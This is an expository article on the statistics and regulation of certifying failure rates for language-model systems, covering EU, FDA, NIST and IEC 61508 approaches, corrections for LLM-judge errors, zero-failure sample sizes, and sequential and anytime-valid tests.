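The draft therefore allows errors that depend on the input but not errors that depend on the decoder's random sampling. In the vial example, it could accept a deterministic model that always misses the same 1% of defective vials, but not a model that samples its outputs and misses only 0.1%. The rule's advantage is that an inspector can reproduce a decision.

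A language model with a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels can meet the draft's definition of a deterministic output. It still would not be accepted, because the draft excludes large language models as a class.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives an example of an error that repeatability would not have prevented. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool for rating the risk of manufacturing deviations (departures from normal procedure). The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, familiar words such as "sterile" were absent, and the tool rated every deviation low or medium, including some that should have been high. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. The pattern emerged only when someone compared several months of ratings by site. This is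 one consultant's account of one client, but it is the same kind of failure as system B's.

The ban on probabilistic models may be dropped from the final annex. The draft received about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) acknowledges on its page for a workshop on the annex, *Good manufacturing practice*, that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. Brendan Cuddy of EMA told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group would decide whether to replace the deterministic-or-probabilistic test with one based on a model's impact and how a manufacturer can reduce the risks.

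At the workshop, which began on June 30, 2026, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, what evidence would justify relying on guardrails (added controls that catch or block bad outputs), and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of safeguards. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. On November 4, 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft, so its ban was not yet in force.

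### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering an approach that would measure variation instead of forbidding it. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19, 2026. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and sets no expectations for the evidence that manufacturers must submit.

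The proposal borrows from the way doctors qualify. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every patient they might meet, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor at work. A generative device would likewise go through FDA's two stages, benchmarking outside the clinic and then clinical confirmation. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, the second stage could range from running the device on past patient data to a prospective trial. One intermediate option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a real clinic but the people providing care do not see its outputs.

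One of the ten benchmark areas includes reproducibility. Testers would run the same case repeatedly, reword it, change the order of the information and hold long conversations. They would set the acceptance criteria in advance, and the judges, including any language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. These requirements are compatible with statistical acceptance, but the paper does not set the central number. According to Innolitics, FDA asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes for the clinical stage, where some studies may be too small for the usual tests of effectiveness.

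FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which has campaigned for this trade since 2024, argues that monitoring finds failures no earlier study could predict. That is probably true of failures that are rare or occur in unusual patients. But patients would be using the device while its failure rate was still poorly known, so whether the trade is justified depends on how much harm a failure could do and how quickly monitoring would detect it.

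Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model in a limited role. The model handles the conversation, a deterministic protocol runs within it, and a clinician supervises. The design resembles O'Neill's, in which ordinary software controls what happens to a sampled output.

### Statistical methods from NIST

NIST has covered the statistics in more detail, although it does not regulate medicines or devices. Its report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, analyzes evaluation results with generalized linear mixed models. These models estimate each question's difficulty and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. In a common version, the probability of success on a question is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A language model with a score of 2 on a typical question succeeds 88% of the time. On a question one unit harder, its score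 is 1 and it succeeds 73% of the time.

NIST applied the method in AI 800-3 to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and to simulated data. It found that the method could correctly estimate accuracy on the wider population and measure the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression. The method also separates the sources of variation in the results. It does not require identical outputs, because it works with probabilities of success. AI 800-3 is a technical report and does not set a failure rate that a system must meet.

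NIST says these results hold only if the statistical model is well specified. Such models often assume that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which would be a poor fit for System B's all-or-nothing failures. Counting failures on freshly drawn inputs requires no assumption about difficulty, so it is easier to defend in a certificate, though it may take more trials.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a first draft of AI 800-2, which collects preliminary practices for evaluating language models and agents with automated benchmarks. Adoption is voluntary, so a developer who follows the practices still has to agree on a failure limit and a confidence level with the customer or regulator who will rely on the result.

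## Writing the claim and judging each output

A failure limit means little unless it specifies what counts as one trial, what counts as a failure and which inputs it covers. In *System acceptance testing*, FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends checking that a response contains or leaves out particular information, since its exact wording will vary. FINOS also calls quality "a sliding scale rather than a fixed bar", which suits a team that is still improving its product, but a certificate needs a fixed standard.

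### From a slogan to a testable claim

Consider an invented company that sells a program for summarizing hospital records. Its brochure makes a weak claim:

> Our summarizer is 99.9% accurate and safe for clinical use.

No test could show this to be false, because "accurate" could refer to words, facts or whole summaries, on any records the company likes. A testable version is longer:

> The summarizer has a probability below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, of making a serious error when it writes a discharge summary for an adult inpatient at Hospital A or B. This claim covers model version 3.2 with prompt version 14, temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.9. A serious error is a missing, invented or wrong allergy, current medicine, dose or main diagnosis. Two physicians compare each summary with the record, and a third settles disagreements. An empty or cut-off summary counts as a serious error. The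 test records are a random sample from July to September 2026. The claim expires on September 30, 2027, or as soon as anyone changes the model, prompt or settings.

The list of serious errors is deliberately narrow. Two physicians may disagree about whether a summary is misleading, but they will usually agree about whether it gives the wrong dose. The company can make a separate claim about lesser mistakes, with a looser limit.

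The rule for empty summaries prevents a tester from making the system look better than it is by quietly dropping them. Judges produce unusable results too. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8% of 52,500 verdicts from language-model judges were unreadable, and the share was 23% for the smallest model. A judge's measured error rate changed by up to 6.1 percentage points, or 61 times the summarizer's limit, depending on whether these verdicts were counted as positive, counted as negative or dropped. The claim should therefore specify in advance how to treat unreadable verdicts.

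The company should also fix the limit before the test. Certification schemes should decide who sets it. Converting the limit into expected harm helps whoever makes that choice. If the two hospitals together produce 400 summaries a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 146 serious errors a year.

### Responses, conversations and hours

The summarizer's unit of trial is one summary. For a chatbot it could be a response, a conversation, a completed task or an hour of service, and the same system has a different failure rate in each unit. If each response fails with probability p, and failures are independent, a conversation of n responses contains at least one failure with probability

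1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 in 10,000 responses fails, about 0.5% of 50-response conversations contain a failure. Limiting failures to 1 in 1,000 such conversations requires a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000 responses.

Failures within a conversation are rarely independent, because a mistake in one response affects the next. Multiplying p by n still gives an upper limit on the failure rate per conversation, provided that p is the average over all positions in such conversations, because clustering can only lower the share of conversations affected. Dividing a per-conversation rate by n does not give an upper limit on the rate per response. In conversations of 50 responses, a failure rate of 0.5% per conversation is consistent with 0.01% per response if each bad conversation contains one failure, or with 0.5% if every response in it fails.

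To get an hourly failure rate, the tester multiplies p by the number of responses per hour. A service that gives 20,000 responses an hour with a p of 1 in 10,000 averages two failures an hour. This rate changes with the number of users, so an hourly claim must state the traffic it assumes.

A failure rate per response is hard to convert into a failure rate per task. An agent may send a faulty database query, read the error message and correct itself, so a task can succeed even if one response fails. An agent can also fail a task even if a judge would accept each of its responses. If the claim is about tasks, the tester should run whole tasks.

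The choice of unit also determines the makeup of the sample. If 90% of conversations have two responses and 10% have 50, the long conversations contain 74% of all responses. A random sample of responses would therefore come mostly from long conversations, which would make up only about a tenth of a random sample of conversations.

### Where the test inputs come from

The operational profile is usually too complicated to write down, so testers approximate it. They can sample from logs, sample separately from groups called strata, or write a program that generates inputs.

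Logs are closest to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test in which a new model continues a uniform sample of recorded conversations. When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predicted and actual frequencies had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. These results are encouraging, but the correlation does not show that the predicted rates were right, because a method that doubled every rate would score a perfect 1. For smaller changes, the method did better in only three of nine categories than an assumption that the old rate would continue.

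One source of error is that a different model gave the earlier replies in the recorded conversations. The new model might have answered the first question differently, and the user might then have asked about something else. Logs also don't cover events that haven't happened yet, such as the opening of a children's ward, and a new product may have no logs at all.

Stratified sampling helps when the difficult inputs are uncommon. Suppose 10% of patients take more than 15 medicines, and the tester samples 1,000 records from this group and 1,000 from everyone else. The summarizer makes 12 serious errors in the first group and one in the second. The tester weights each rate by the group's share of real use:

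0.10 × 1.2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.21%

Pooling the 2,000 records would treat the difficult group as half of all patients and give 0.65%. The weights come from past use, so they can go out of date. A danger that nobody thought to make into a stratum also gets no extra attention.

A program written to generate test inputs can produce ones that logs rarely contain. In Lumos, a specification language from Chaudhary and colleagues, the programmer defines a graph of related items and sets the probability of choosing each one. In a test for harmful conversations, the items are harmful questions, and links connect those with similar meanings. The program follows a random path along the links and sends the questions to the model in that order. The whole conversation is one trial, which fails if any answer is harmful.

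The guarantee covers only the distribution of inputs that the generator produces. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenes with right turns in the rain. That rate applies to scenes that a program assembled, and nobody has shown that real roads produce the same mix. A generator also leaves out any phrase or situation its programmer did not think of.

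Tests of agents also differ from real use, because a test should not issue real refunds. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing a customer-service agent with simulated customers, which took less than ten minutes for 100 conversations. Any tool that stores or changes data was replaced with an imitation. The tests caught failed tool calls but did not cover delays, stored state or the behavior of the real databases. A claim based on these tests can cover which tool the agent chose and what it requested, but not whether the customer received the refund.

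### What a judge's mistakes do to a rare failure rate

The summarizer's test takes about 3,000 summaries if no failures are allowed. Having two physicians read them all is expensive, so the company may want a language model to judge them instead. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs it flags.

Overall agreement with humans, such as the 80% Broadwater and Broadwater measured, is not enough to determine either number. If 1% of outputs are failures, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the humans 99% of the time.

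False alarms overwhelm real failures when failures are rare. Take a system that fails once in 10,000 outputs and a judge that flags 80% of failures and 1 in 1,000 good outputs. In a million outputs:

| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 80 |
| Good outputs | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

The judge produces about ten false alarms for every real failure, and only 7% of its flags are correct. The raw flag rate is nearly 11 times the true failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a milder case, in which 0.1% of posts break the rules and the judge's false-alarm rate is also 0.1%. About half the flags are false, and the measured rate is 90% too high even though the judge misses a tenth of the violations.

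With 3,000 outputs and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even a perfect system would fail a zero-failure test 95% of the time if every flag counted as a failure. But such a test would produce only about three flags, so physicians can review each one and dismiss the false alarms.

Missed failures are a harder problem, because nobody reviews them. If the true failure rate is θ and the sensitivity is s, each trial produces a confirmed failure with probability θ × s. A test of 3,000 outputs with no confirmed failures shows, with 95% confidence, that θ × s is below 0.1%. If the sensitivity is 80%, θ is therefore below 0.125%. The tester can lower this bound to 0.1% by running 1.25 times as many trials, or about 3,750, if there are still no confirmed failures.

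That calculation treats the sensitivity as known. Suppose instead that it is estimated from a test in which the judge flagged 40 of 50 known failures. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the tester can calculate the bounds on the sensitivity and on the rate of confirmed failures at 97.5% each. The sensitivity is then at least 66% and the rate at most 0.123%, so the bound on θ is about 0.19%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take nearly 5,600 summaries without a confirmed failure.

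At 1 failure in 10,000, physicians would need to read about 500,000 random summaries to find the 50 known failures. The company could instead collect errors from an older, worse model, or insert errors by deleting an allergy or changing a dose. This saves a great deal of work, but the judge may detect planted errors more easily than the ones the current model makes.

Physicians could instead read a random sample of the summaries that the judge did not flag. This requires no assumption about the judge's sensitivity, but it does not reduce the amount of reading. They would have to read about 3,000 unflagged summaries without finding an error to show that the error rate among them is below 0.1%, and reading 3,000 summaries without any judge would show the same. An automated judge therefore reduces the work of a zero-failure test only if the tester has other good evidence of its sensitivity.

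### Correcting the flag rate

A developer who wants an estimate of the failure rate, and expects too many flags to review, can correct for both kinds of mistake. With f as the false-alarm rate, the judge flags a fraction s of the failures and a fraction f of everything else:

flag rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for the failure rate gives

θ = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. It works whenever the judge flags failures more often than good outputs. For example, if a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 2.78% of outputs, the estimated failure rate is (2.78 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 1%.

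The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the tester assumed that f was 1.5%, the same flags would imply a failure rate of 1.63%. At 2.5%, they would imply 0.36%. The size of the human-labelled sample therefore limits the estimate's precision, however many outputs the judge labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, built a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. (They define sensitivity in terms of correct outputs, the reverse of the usage here.) The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

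[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n + θ² × s(1 − s) / m₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) / m₀] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and good outputs in the human-labelled sample. When failures are rare, θ² is tiny and the last term dominates. Most of the human labels should then go to good outputs, to pin down the false-alarm rate. This differs from the zero-failure test with reviewed flags, where only the sensitivity matters.

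Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy tested.

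They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots, using votes from the Chatbot Arena website and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

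Their condition is much stricter for rare failures. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, and the system fails 1% of the time, the judge must be wrong less than about 1% of the time for the correction to be worthwhile. If the system fails once in 10,000 outputs, the judge must be wrong less than about once in 10,000 judgments.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different route that never estimates the judge's two error rates. The judge labels a large random sample, and humans and the judge both label a small one. The estimate is

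judge's flag rate on the large sample − average of (judge's label − human's label) on the small sample

The second term measures how far the judge is off on average. The method requires no assumption about the judge's quality, but both samples must come from the same population, and the human-labelled sample must not be used to train or adjust the judge. A bad judge widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

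*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies the judge's labels by a weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a well-chosen weight its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

A worked case shows why tuning matters. The judge flags 2.78% of 100,000 outputs. Humans label another 1,000 and find ten failures, of which the judge flagged eight. It also flagged 20 good outputs. The standard large-sample formulas give:

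| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 2.78% | ±0.10 |
| Human labels only | 1.00% | ±0.62 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 0.97% | ±1.16 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.98% | ±0.92 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.99% | ±0.55 |

The uncorrected judge gives the narrowest interval, but its answer is wrong. Untuned prediction-powered inference does worse than the human labels alone, because the judge and the humans disagree on 22 outputs and there are only ten failures. Tuning helps, but 100,000 judge labels reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 280. These formulas are also rough approximations with so few failures, so a certificate should not rely on them.

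Rogan and Gladen's correction looks worst in the table, but it has an advantage when the human-labelled sample is not random. If the tester fills half of that sample with failures, the judge flags 41% of it on average and the humans flag 50%. Prediction-powered inference would then add nine percentage points to the flag rate, giving an estimated failure rate of 11.8%. Rogan and Gladen's correction would still give about 1%, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both samples. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations where the two samples had different accuracy.

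### Limiting the judge's error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, works as follows:

1. Sort the human-labelled outputs into four counts, according to whether the human and the judge each called the output a failure. Count the flagged and unflagged outputs in the larger sample that only the judge labelled.
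2. Use the human-labelled outputs to calculate a plausible range for the sensitivity and another for the false-alarm rate. The standard setting is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a starting assumption that all values are equally likely.
3. Find the three rates that make all six counts most probable, while keeping the judge's two rates inside their ranges.

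The ranges matter because uncertainty about the judge wastes most of the information in its labels. Without them, Shen and colleagues show, the variance for large samples is the variance from human labels alone, multiplied by

1 − ρ² × (share of all outputs that only the judge labelled)

where ρ is the correlation between the human's and the judge's labels. Tuned prediction-powered inference has the same limit. For the judge with 80% sensitivity and 2% false alarms, at a 1% failure rate, ρ² is about 0.22, so even unlimited judge labels cut the variance by only 22%. For the earlier case of 1 failure in 10,000, the cut is about 6%. If the tester somehow knew the first judge's exact error rates, 100 judge labels for each human label would cut the variance by 96%.

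The gains in practice were smaller. Shen and colleagues estimated the error rate of a small Qwen model that classified comments as toxic or not, and the share of unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B in the SafeRLHF dataset. Compared with the best-known alternatives, the method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% in both cases, roughly the same improvement as collecting 10% more human labels. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the comments and over 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when human labels were few.

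The method did badly on rare failures. In simulations with a true failure rate of 1% and a judge that was right 99% of the time, the average estimate was 2.0% with 25 human labels and 1.8% with 100. The mean squared error with 100 labels was 0.006, about 60 times what the human labels alone would give. Occasional, wildly inaccurate estimates probably explain this large error. More than a third of samples of 100 labels contain no failures, so they can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

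Shen and colleagues acknowledge that ranges for the judge's error rates introduce bias if they miss the true values. Their theory covers only fixed values for these rates, not ranges estimated from the data. For a 1% failure rate, a mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. The method may help a developer track a fairly common failure with few human labels, but it does not give the upper bound that a certificate needs.

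Several of the same researchers designed a test for that purpose in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It tests directly whether a failure rate is below a limit. They work out when an imperfect judge makes a good system more likely to pass than human labels alone would. They too found a significant gap between practical methods and a test given the judge's exact error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing a judge's error rates between models without justification, because the judge may make different mistakes on each model's outputs. A company would therefore need to justify closing the gap with error rates from an earlier product. The paper's reporting checklist covers whether and how evaluators corrected the scores, the size of the human-labelled sample, the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and the sources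 of chance included in the final interval. For the summarizer, the claim would need an extra sentence saying that a language model screened the summaries, physicians reviewed every flag, and the screen had caught 40 of 50 known errors made by the same version of the summarizer.

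## How many samples a failure-rate claim needs

Claiming with 95% confidence that the hospital summarizer makes fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 summaries requires 2,995 trials with no failures. This figure assumes that the trials are independent, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that each trial uses a new input from the operational profile, so repeated samples of one input don't count as new trials.

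### The zero-failure formula

If a system's true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Let alpha be one minus the confidence level, so that alpha is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The tester wants a system exactly at the limit to pass with a probability of at most alpha:

(1 − p)^n ≤ alpha

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest n gives

n = ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p)

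rounded up to a whole number. Systems worse than the limit pass even less often, so the formula covers them too. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the calculation is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

| Failure limit | Trials, 95% confidence | Trials, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
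| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million | 11 months |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | about 461 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion | 95 years |

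Each entry in the 95% column is close to three divided by the limit, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It also gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, which is about 3/n. A developer who reports 500 runs without a failure has shown, at 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.6%. At 99% confidence, the three becomes 4.6.

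Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only 54% more. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so a service with a million requests a day needs no more trials than one with a thousand. It may need a stricter limit, though, because the same failure rate would harm more people.

### The bound after some failures

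Suppose one of the 2,995 summaries contains a serious error. The observed rate is 0.033%, a third of the limit, but the test has failed. The *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which two statisticians published in 1934, gives the rate that the results still support. With x failures in n trials, the upper bound u is the solution of

sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) × u^k × (1 − u)^(n − k) = alpha

The left side of the equation is the probability of x or fewer failures when the true failure rate is u. Any higher rate would make so few failures even less likely. With x = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. One failure in 2,995 trials gives an upper bound of 0.158%, and two failures give 0.210%.

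Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which also gives a lower bound and splits alpha equally between the two. This suits a study that reports a range. A certificate needs only the upper bound, and using the two-sided version at 95% would raise the number of failure-free trials required from 2,995 to 3,688.

The interval in many introductory textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless when a test finds no failures. Its width is then zero, which would imply that the system never fails.

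### Acceptance plans and the risk of rejecting a good system

An acceptance plan (n, c) accepts the system if at most c of n trials fail. The tester finds n by setting the Clopper-Pearson bound for c failures equal to the limit. Each extra allowed failure makes the test longer, but a good system is then less likely to fail it by bad luck. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed (c) | Trials (n) | Chance of rejecting a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of rejecting a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 |
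|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 2.6% | 61% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 0.8% | 54% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | below 0.01% | 23% |

All five plans give the customer the same protection, because a system at the limit passes each of them 5% of the time. Quality engineers call this 5% the *consumer's risk*. The chance of rejecting a good system is the *producer's risk*, and it depends on the system's true failure rate.

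A developer who expects a true rate of 1 in 10,000, and wants at most a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, needs the plan with 6,294 trials and two allowed failures. If the true rate is only half the limit, even 17,000 trials leave nearly a one-in-four chance of rejection. Improving such a system before testing it is often cheaper than paying for a test long enough to show that it barely meets the limit.

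The tester can stop a zero-failure test at the first failure, because later trials can't change the verdict. For a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, the test would then take about 950 trials on average. Stopping early to accept a system requires a test designed for that.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed such a test for inspecting military supplies during the Second World War. The tester names a good rate and a bad rate, and after every trial calculates how much more probable the results are under the bad rate than under the good one:

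ratio = (bad rate / good rate)^failures × ((1 − bad rate) / (1 − good rate))^passes

Take a good rate of 1 in 10,000, a bad rate of 1 in 1,000, and a 5% risk of error in each direction. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.9991. The stopping rule is:

1. Reject the system if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19.
2. Accept it if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.
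3. Otherwise, run another trial.

With no failures, the ratio falls to 1/19 after ln(19)/0.0009005 trials, or 3,270. A failure pushes the ratio back up, and it takes about 2,560 further trials to make up for it:

| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came by trial | Accept at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,270 |
| 1 | – | 5,828 |
| 2 | 1,846 | 8,386 |
| 3 | 4,404 | 10,944 |

A single failure never leads to rejection, but two failures in the first 1,846 trials do. A system with the good rate takes about 4,200 trials on average, a third fewer than the 6,294 that the fixed plan with similar risks requires. But nobody can say beforehand how long the test will last. If the true rate lies between the two named rates, the ratio can stay between the acceptance and rejection limits for a long time, so the tester should set a maximum number of trials and treat reaching it as a rejection.

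Wald's thresholds are approximate, so the chance of accepting a system at the bad rate can slightly exceed 5%. A tester who needs a strict 5% limit can wait until the ratio falls to 1/20, which takes 3,327 trials if there are no failures.

### Stopping at will and testing again

An ordinary confidence bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand. But a tester might plan 2,995 trials, see one failure, and continue to 4,742 because a plan of that length allows one failure. After a second failure, the tester would continue to 6,294, and so on.

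Each of these plans wrongly accepts a system exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but the tester accepts if any of them does. The chance of a false certificate is therefore 5% at the first stopping point, 7.6% by the second, 9.4% by the third and 10.8% by the fourth. It keeps rising, and a tester who could keep sampling indefinitely would eventually certify the system while still claiming 95% confidence.

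*Anytime-valid* bounds solve this problem, and a bet shows how. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Every pass multiplies the money by 1.0009009, and every failure cuts it to a tenth. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the bet is fair:

0.999 × 1.0009009 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who makes only fair or losing bets, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The tester can therefore check the gambler's money after every trial and certify the system as soon as the money reaches $20. The risk of a false certificate is at most 5%, however often the tester checks and whatever the reason for stopping.

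The gambler's money is the inverse of Wald's ratio, so it reaches $20 after 3,327 trials without a failure. Being able to stop at any time requires 11% more trials than the fixed test's 2,995. The multipliers come from a guess that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. If the guess is wrong, the test may take longer, but its 5% guarantee still holds. To get a running upper bound, the tester keeps a separate account for each possible failure rate and rules out every rate whose account has reached $20.

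*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies the idea to one prompt at a time. The program samples answers until it can certify that the model's failure probability on that prompt is below or above a limit. If it can certify neither within a set number of samples, it declines to answer. Mohandas tested Llama 3.3 70B with a limit of 40% and at most 40 samples. The program certified all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events.

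The reported sample counts don't match the published formula. At these settings, the formula requires at least 17 samples to certify a prompt, even if every answer passes, but the easy questions took 9.3 on average. The formula's margin of error also shrinks slightly too fast to guarantee the result for unlimited sampling, though the cap of 40 samples makes this less important.

The method would be impractical for rare failures in any case. Its margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how little counts of rare failures vary. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3.4 million failure-free trials, roughly a thousand times as many as the betting method.

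These bounds don't help if the tester discards a failed test and starts again. A system at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so ten separate attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one pass. The simplest remedy is to keep one running count of all the trials. Alternatively, the tester can divide the 5% risk among a set number of attempts. With two attempts, each needs 97.5% confidence and 3,688 trials without a failure.

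Daniels and Tudor say that testing must start again after a failure or a change to the software. They compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that failed ten times, after which its developers fixed all ten defects. Neither program has a known defect, but the second probably has more undiscovered ones. Daniels and Tudor are right that tests passed by the old version are not evidence about the repaired one. But a failure alone doesn't require a restart if the acceptance plan allowed for it and nobody has changed the system.

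A new version therefore needs a new test, which gives developers a loophole. A developer who changes a comma in the prompt after each rejection gets the same ten chances as one who retests an unchanged system. A certificate should list every earlier attempt, including those on slightly different versions.

### The figures in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the non-binding annex on software with an operating history, applies the rule of three to the standard's four safety integrity levels. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its 2010 table:

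| Level | Allowed failures per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% | Failure-free demands, 99% | Failure-free hours for continuous operation, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion |

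The annex uses the strict end of each range. Level 4 allows up to one failure in 10,000 demands, but the annex's 300,000 clean demands show a rate below 1 in 100,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end and arrives at 30,000. Either choice is defensible, but a certificate should state the rate, because the level alone leaves it unclear by a factor of ten.

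Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because they found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin of developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim a level. In one typical case, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. These hours don't count as independent trials, because what the system does depends on everything that has happened since it was switched on. The only plausible trial is a whole session from start-up to shutdown, and no two sessions are likely to have had exactly the same inputs.

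They also give an example of a condition that nobody had thought to vary. A developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

They require the program to be deterministic. A language model that samples its outputs doesn't meet this condition, but the arithmetic still holds as long as each trial uses a freshly drawn input. They also require every failure to be detected, which is harder to achieve because automated judges miss some.

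The standards body IEC has revised Annex D for a third edition, with new wording, explanations and examples, so the figures may change. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### One failure in a billion

Aircraft makers often need far lower failure rates than these. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software for them. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and took as their example a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours:

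| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

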